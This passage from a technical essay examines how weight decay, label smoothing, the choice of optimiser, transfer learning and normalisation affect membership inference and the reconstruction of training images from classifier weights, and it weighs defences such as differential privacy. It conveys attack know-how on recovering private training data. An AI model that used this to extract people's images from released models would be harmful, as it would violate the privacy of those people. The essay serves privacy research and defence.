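Label smoothing is another regulariser that weakens some attacks and strengthens others. It trains a network to give the correct class a probability below 100%, such as 90%, and to spread the rest over the other classes. Kaya and colleagues found that it cut the advantage of the loss-threshold attack by 43% but consistently helped the trained attack, by up to 59% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that the network fits the smoothed targets more closely on training images than on new ones, which gives its outputs on training images a recognisable pattern.

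Lukas Struppek and colleagues reported in 2024 that ordinary label smoothing also makes model inversion easier, whereas negative smoothing makes it harder. Negative smoothing sets the target for the correct class above 100% and the targets for the others below zero. Torp, Smith and Breuer tested negative smoothing on a face-recognition network in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (2026). The share of inverted images that a separate classifier matched to the right person fell from 88.2% to 16.0%, while test accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.6%.

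A measure of the statistical dependence between the images and the network's first internal representation fell only from 71.66 to 71.64. Torp and colleagues class negative smoothing as a defence that obstructs the gradient steps of an inversion attack. It may therefore make the attack's search harder without removing information about the images.

They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. One reached 99.6% accuracy on its training set and 0.1% on new images, so it had memorised its labels almost completely, yet inversion failed. Inversion relies on features shared by a class, and after shuffling, no class corresponds to one person's face. Inversion can therefore fail even when a network has memorised its labels. The experiment does not show whether an attack based on the stationarity condition could recover individual photographs.

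### How sensitivity can fall while reconstruction improves

Training is stable if no single sample can move the weights far. Reconstruction depends on whether the weights form an equation that an attacker can solve for the samples. A sample's contribution to the weights can be small and still easy to identify if little else is mixed in with it.

A linear classifier with one training sample shows both properties. Suppose the sample has length 1 and label +1, and the initial weights are random noise of length 20, perpendicular to the sample. We train the classifier with the logistic loss for a million steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The final weights are a multiple of the sample plus the remaining noise. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the weights and the sample, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

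| λ | Weight along the sample | Remaining noise | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 | 20 | 0.42 |
| 0.0001 | 7.23 | 7.4 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0 | 1.00 |

The weight along the sample is also the distance the weights would move if the sample were absent. It equals the sample's output margin, and the output would be zero without training on the sample. Raising λ shrinks this weight, so the sample affects the weights less and its membership is harder to detect from slightly noisy or rounded outputs. But the weights become a cleaner copy of the sample, because weight decay removes the initial noise much faster than it reduces the sample's contribution.

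The example also suggests why the attack in *ImpMIA* did not need weight decay. An attacker who has the weights and the true sample can compute their inner product, which is 9.21 at λ = 0. If the sample were replaced by an unrelated 3,072-entry vector with the same norm, the inner product would typically be about 0.4. The noise hardly affects this comparison, even though it makes the weights look much less like the sample. Noise affects reconstruction much more because the attacker has no candidate sample to compare with the weights.

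An attacker could in principle turn membership inference into reconstruction by testing every possible image. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, proved that this works when the attacker designs the data distribution, but not in general. In their basic construction, the training samples come from a known list of n²/δ candidates, where δ is, up to a constant, the allowed chance of failure. For 500 samples and δ = 0.1, the list has 2.5 million entries, and the false-positive rate must be around 0.000004%. Natural photographs don't come from such a list, and the detection rates in *ImpMIA* are reported at a false-positive rate thousands of times higher.

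### From no weight decay to too much

No experiment has measured memorised labels, membership leakage and reconstruction on the same networks across a full range of λ, but separate results suggest an order in which the three measures change as λ varies.

Without weight decay, a network with standard initial weights can fit every label and leak membership while reconstruction fails because of noise from the initial weights. As the weight decay strength λ increases from zero, reconstruction should change first, at around a few ten-thousandths, which is enough to remove most of this noise in Buzaglo and colleagues' two-class networks. A penalty this weak may still let the network fit every label, and membership leakage may fall slightly, stay the same or rise, depending on the attack.

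At higher values of λ, the network begins to misclassify unusual samples whether or not it has trained on them, so it no longer memorises their labels in Feldman's sense. Most membership attacks also weaken. But these samples remain in the stationarity condition. In the logistic-regression example, the unusual sample's multiplier is 22% of the maximum when the model memorises its label (k = 10) and 60% when it does not (k = 1). The maximum falls as λ rises, but a misclassified sample can still contribute heavily to the weights relative to well-classified ones. A regulariser can therefore stop a network from memorising a label while leaving the image open to reconstruction.

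A λ large enough to drive a deep network's weights to zero removes all three risks but also makes the classifier useless. Weight decay mainly helps the attacker in a range of λ well below that point. Longer training should widen this range, because it lowers the λ needed to remove the noise, while the λ at which the network stops fitting its labels depends mostly on the data and the architecture.

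## Does the effect carry over to other optimisers, larger models and real training?

Buzaglo and colleagues ran their weight decay sweep with plain gradient descent, on small networks and at most 500 images. Developers train nearly all large language models and vision transformers with other optimisers, such as Adam, AdamW and Muon (Gronich and Vardi, 2026, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*). These optimisers use different rules to turn gradients into weight changes, which lead to different solutions, so the final weights may not satisfy the equation that the attack assumes.

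### Gradient descent, Adam and Muon

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so all the weights move at similar speeds. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once, splitting the proposed update into perpendicular directions and giving each the same strength.

Habani and colleagues compared standard networks with two hidden layers, each trained on 500 images with one of the three optimisers. They took the two-class networks trained with gradient descent from Haim and colleagues. They attacked each network with a stationarity condition adapted to its optimiser. The table shows the average SSIM of the 30 best matches for attacks without a prior.

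| Task | Muon | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two classes | 0.431 | 0.346 | 0.249 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.551 | 0.229 | 0.138 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.534 | 0.383 | 0.207 |

Training with Muon led to many recognisable reconstructions, gradient descent to a handful and Adam to almost none. Differences in accuracy do not explain these gaps. On two-class CIFAR-10, the network trained with gradient descent classified 77% of new images correctly, and the other two classified 79%. Under all three optimisers, the recognisable reconstructions came only from samples near the smallest output margin.

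Habani and colleagues attribute the ranking to how much the limiting stationarity condition depends on the exact weights and how quickly training approaches that limit.

A linear classifier with one training sample, x = (3, −1, 2) with label +1, shows how the condition can lose information. Gradient descent approaches the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives the sample an output of 1. That vector is (3, −1, 2)/14, a scaled copy of the sample. Adam instead tends towards weights whose largest absolute value is as small as possible, here (1, −1, 1)/6. These weights reveal only the signs of the sample's entries, so the sample (1, −5, 4) would lead to weights in the same direction.

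In a deep network, Adam's condition still involves the network's gradients at the training images, so it can reveal more than signs. But Habani and colleagues proved that, at a typical limit point, it gives at most one independent equation per margin sample. For 100 margin images from CIFAR-10, that is at most 100 equations for 307,300 unknowns, whereas gradient descent gives about four million equations. Under some further assumptions, an attacker could change the true images continuously and still satisfy Adam's condition.

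Muon's condition also depends less on the exact weights than gradient descent's does. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, Muon's condition typically fixes 1,998 quantities, while gradient descent's fixes about a million. By this measure, gradient descent should leak more than Muon, so something else must explain why Muon leaks more.

Speed is the more likely reason. Muon and Adam reduced the training loss to about 10^(−7) within 10,000 steps, while gradient descent needed a million. Habani and colleagues therefore set out to retrain all the two-class CIFAR-10 networks until the loss was below 10^(−8). They attacked the retrained networks with a penalty on invalid pixel values.

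| Training images | Muon | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.585 | 0.449 | 0.181 |
| 100 | 0.698 | 0.623 | 0.149 |
| 500 | 0.613 | 0.234 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 0.419 | 0.300 | 0.120 |

With 100 training images, gradient descent's score was almost as high as Muon's. The large gap at 500 images is suspect because that row exactly repeats the original networks' scores, which suggests that nobody retrained them. Gradient descent also scored higher with 1,000 images than with 500, although larger training sets are normally harder to attack. In three other architectures trained on 500 images, the scores for Muon and gradient descent differed by at most 0.03.

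In the networks labelled "Muon", Muon trained only the matrix between the two hidden layers, and gradient descent trained the rest. The first layer, whose weights combine the training images, therefore had the same kind of stationarity condition as in the gradient descent networks. This makes faster convergence a better explanation for Muon's lead than any special property of the solution it converges to.

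Adam's resistance is more consistent, but the theory behind it has limits. Gronich and Vardi proved that Adam approaches a KKT point of the version of the problem that minimises the largest weight instead of the weight length. Their proof assumes a smooth network (which excludes ReLU), a learning rate that falls over time, and weights that converge to a direction that separates the data. It also leaves out the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator in practice to prevent division by zero. They cite an earlier analysis by Wang and colleagues, which found that Adam behaves like gradient descent once this constant dominates. Very long training could shrink the gradients enough for that to happen, and Adam might then lose some of its resistance.

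### Where AdamW applies weight decay

In gradient descent, penalising large weights in the loss is the same as shrinking every weight slightly at each step, but in Adam the two differ. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam adds λθ to the gradient and then rescales the sum. AdamW leaves the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks the weights separately.

If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam should converge only where the gradient of the regularised loss is zero, which is the same condition that holds under gradient descent with weight decay. In the one-sample example, the weights would again be a multiple of (3, −1, 2). An ordinary L2 penalty could therefore remove the resistance to reconstruction that Adam shows without one. The comparison by Habani and colleagues does not test this, because it varies the optimiser but not the weight decay.

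AdamW leads elsewhere. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the following problem:

minimise the training loss subject to |θⱼ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight j.

Let Gⱼ be the derivative of the training loss, without any penalty, with respect to weight j. Under an L2 penalty, every weight satisfies θⱼ = −Gⱼ/λ. Under AdamW, the KKT conditions give

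θⱼ = −sign(Gⱼ)/λ wherever Gⱼ is not zero.

Only the signs of the derivatives remain, not their sizes. For the single sample (3, −1, 2), AdamW converges to (1, −1, 1)/λ. Changing λ rescales these weights but gives no more information about the sample. With several samples, λ can also change the direction of the weights, because it sets how far the loss can fall before the weights reach their limits.

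The theorem assumes that each step uses the whole training set and that the loss is differentiable everywhere, which again excludes ReLU networks. The limit it describes can also be far from the weights of a real model. With λ = 0.01, the bound on each weight is 100, while standard initial weights in the CIFAR-10 network are around 0.026. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that AdamW pushed steadily in one direction would need about 100,000 steps to get 63% of the way to the bound.

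Before that limit, AdamW erases the initial weights at the same rate per step as gradient descent with the same η and λ. But Adam rescales the gradient separately for each pixel's weight, so what remains is not a simple blend of training images. In the one-sample example, its first step is in the direction of (1, −1, 1) rather than that of the sample, (3, −1, 2). Removing the initial noise may therefore help an attacker less than under gradient descent.

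Xie and Li study convergence, not reconstruction, and Habani and colleagues do not include AdamW, so neither paper shows how AdamW's weight decay affects reconstruction. A developer who uses AdamW cannot tell from the sweep by Buzaglo and colleagues whether increasing weight decay would raise the risk of reconstruction, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### Classifiers built on pretrained models

Many developers build image classifiers by using a large pretrained model to turn each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and training a small classifier on those vectors. Oz and colleagues showed that attacks on this form of transfer learning can recover much larger photographs than earlier attacks could.

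The experiments used four pretrained vision transformers, which convert a 224×224-pixel photograph into 768 numbers. A network with one hidden layer of 500 units was trained on the output of each transformer, using 100 photographs of food or of animals and plants. Most of these classifiers labelled more than 95% of new images correctly, so the attack does not depend on a model that generalises badly.

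The attack first recovers the feature vectors from the small classifier, then searches for an image that the pretrained model would convert into each vector. Recovering feature vectors first greatly reduces the number of unknowns. The classifier's roughly 385,000 weights give five times as many equations as there are unknowns in 100 feature vectors and their multipliers. Finding the pixels directly would involve about 15 million unknowns, because each photograph of that size has 150,528 pixel values.

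Many of the recovered images clearly resembled their training photographs, and the best matches again came from samples near the margin. But resemblance is weaker evidence here than in the CIFAR-10 experiments. For CLIP, one of the pretrained models, Oz and colleagues used an image generator to turn the recovered vectors into pictures, and it produced natural-looking pictures of the right kind of object even from poorly recovered vectors. They also rescaled each recovered CLIP vector to the true vector's length, which an attacker would not know.

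Each conversion took about half an hour, so choosing which vectors to convert is another difficulty. In the main experiments, the researchers used the true feature vectors to choose the 40 best candidates. They also tried their clustering method on 25,000 candidates from a food classifier and converted only the averages of the 45 largest clusters. This produced recognisable versions of training photographs without using the training set to choose which vectors to convert.

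All these classifiers were trained with weight decay, and the study has no comparison without it. It does show that the attack can succeed before a developer would normally stop training. In one network, accuracy on new images kept improving until step 10,000, long after the number of good reconstructions had begun to level off.

The attack also worked on training sets of 2,000 images, although it recovered more when the classifier had many weights relative to the number of images. It worked poorly on classifiers with a single linear layer, which are common in transfer learning. Oz and colleagues left open what happens when developers also retrain the whole pretrained model.

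### Larger networks trained from scratch

Attempts to recover images directly from larger networks have produced poor results. Wen and colleagues ran the attack of Haim and colleagues on VGG16 networks trained on 1,000 to 20,000 photographs of faces. The SSIM between a reconstruction and its nearest training image averaged 0.039 to 0.047, about what unrelated images would score. With 1,000 faces, the average memorisation score in Feldman's sense was 1.000, so the networks had completely memorised the training labels. Low averages don't rule out a few good reconstructions, and Haim and colleagues designed the attack for two-class networks, but these results give no evidence that the attack works at this scale.

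The number of training images is one obstacle to reconstruction. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and their multipliers make up about 77 million unknowns. The equations could determine the images only if at most about 3,600 images had non-negligible multipliers. Membership inference has far fewer unknowns, since the attacker already has the candidate images and needs only one coefficient for each. This helps explain why the attack in *ImpMIA* works on such networks when reconstruction does not. With 250,000 candidates, it detected 3.0% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

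In that attack, the largest coefficients also belonged to training images fairly close to the decision boundary. The margin pattern may therefore persist in realistic networks, but the attack favours such images by design, so part of the pattern would appear anyway.

Augmentation complicates the equations further. If training crops each image at any of 81 positions and sometimes flips it, the network trains on up to 162 versions of each image. The stationarity condition then contains a gradient for each version, and the first-layer weights of a fully connected network mix many shifted copies of each image. An attacker who knew the augmentation could still search for one original per image and compute its versions. Each image would then add one unknown picture and up to 162 unknown coefficients, so the search would be slower and probably harder than without augmentation.

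Skip connections are not an obstacle in principle, because the stationarity condition under an L2 penalty does not require a homogeneous network. Batch normalisation is a more serious problem. It rescales each unit's input to a standard spread across the current batch of images, so doubling the weights that feed into it barely changes the output. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the normalisation, scaling these weights does not change the loss, so the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to them. But stationarity requires the gradient to be −λ times the weights, which makes it parallel to them. Both conditions can then hold only if the weights are zero.

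A layer followed by batch normalisation therefore cannot satisfy the exact condition with weights of ordinary size, no matter how long training lasts. The attack in *ImpMIA* still finds a membership signal in ResNet-18, which normally uses batch normalisation, so the gradients of the training images must leave some trace in the weights. Normalisation layers can also help an attacker because they store statistics about the training data. Wen and colleagues found that a model inversion attack using these statistics became less effective when they stopped the layers from updating the statistics.

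Ordinary training can be long enough for weight decay to matter. The ResNet-18 networks in *ImpMIA* trained for about 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. They also used momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step and in effect multiplied the learning rate by ten. If the learning rate stayed constant, weight decay shrank the contribution of the initial weights to about 0.005% of its original size. Erasing the initial weights therefore doesn't take a million passes through the data, although erasing them is not enough to make the stationarity condition hold.

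### Which defences carry guarantees?

Differentially private training is the only proposed defence against reconstruction that carries a formal guarantee. It caps the size of each sample's gradient and adds random noise at every step. Replacing one training sample can then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability that practical methods allow. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

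Suppose an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain image from a model trained without it. With ε = 1, training on the image can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%. Reconstruction is still unlikely at ε = 8, but there is little protection against membership inference, because the odds that a sample was in the training set can rise by a factor of almost 3,000.

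Wen and colleagues note that such protection often reduces performance. The size of this reduction depends strongly on the size of the training set. In the logistic regression example based on the method of Chaudhuri and colleagues, the noise was much larger than the weights with 500 samples. With 50,000 samples, it would be only about a third as long as the longest possible weight vector. Private training is therefore likely to reduce performance most for small training sets, which are also the most vulnerable to reconstruction attacks.

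Differentially private training also makes the choice of λ less important for privacy. The weight decay step uses no training data, so it does not weaken the guarantee. If a developer fixes λ in advance, the same ε applies whether λ is large, small or zero.

Withholding the weights blocks the attacks that need them. An attacker could query the model and train a copy on its answers, but a stationarity attack on the copy would tend to recover the attacker's own queries instead of the original training images, because the copy's weights would depend on those queries. Wen and colleagues found that several other attacks, especially the stronger ones, did worse on copies than on the original models. But withholding the weights does not guarantee privacy, because membership inference often needs only a model's outputs, and Barzilai and colleagues reconstructed training images from kernel models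 through queries alone.

Switching to Adam hardly changed accuracy in the experiments by Habani and colleagues, but they stress that it gives no formal guarantee. Their theory covers only attacks based on stationarity, and an L2 penalty could bring back the equation that Adam otherwise avoids. The secret shift that Refael and colleagues proposed has even less support, because they tested it on an edited network and an attacker might be able to infer the shift.

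Lowering λ is also a weak defence. Any protection probably comes from the noise left over from the initial weights, which hides the training images only if the attacker doesn't know those weights. A developer who fine-tunes a public model starts from weights that anyone can download, so an attacker can subtract them. Removing weight decay would then leave the attacker with much the same information as before.

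Lowering λ may reduce accuracy, as Oz and colleagues warn, and may make membership inference easier, since strong weight decay often weakens it. The evidence that weight decay aids reconstruction comes from small networks trained with gradient descent, which is too narrow a basis for lowering λ as a general privacy measure. It is still enough to justify testing for reconstruction before releasing the weights of a small classifier trained on sensitive images, particularly if training included weight decay.
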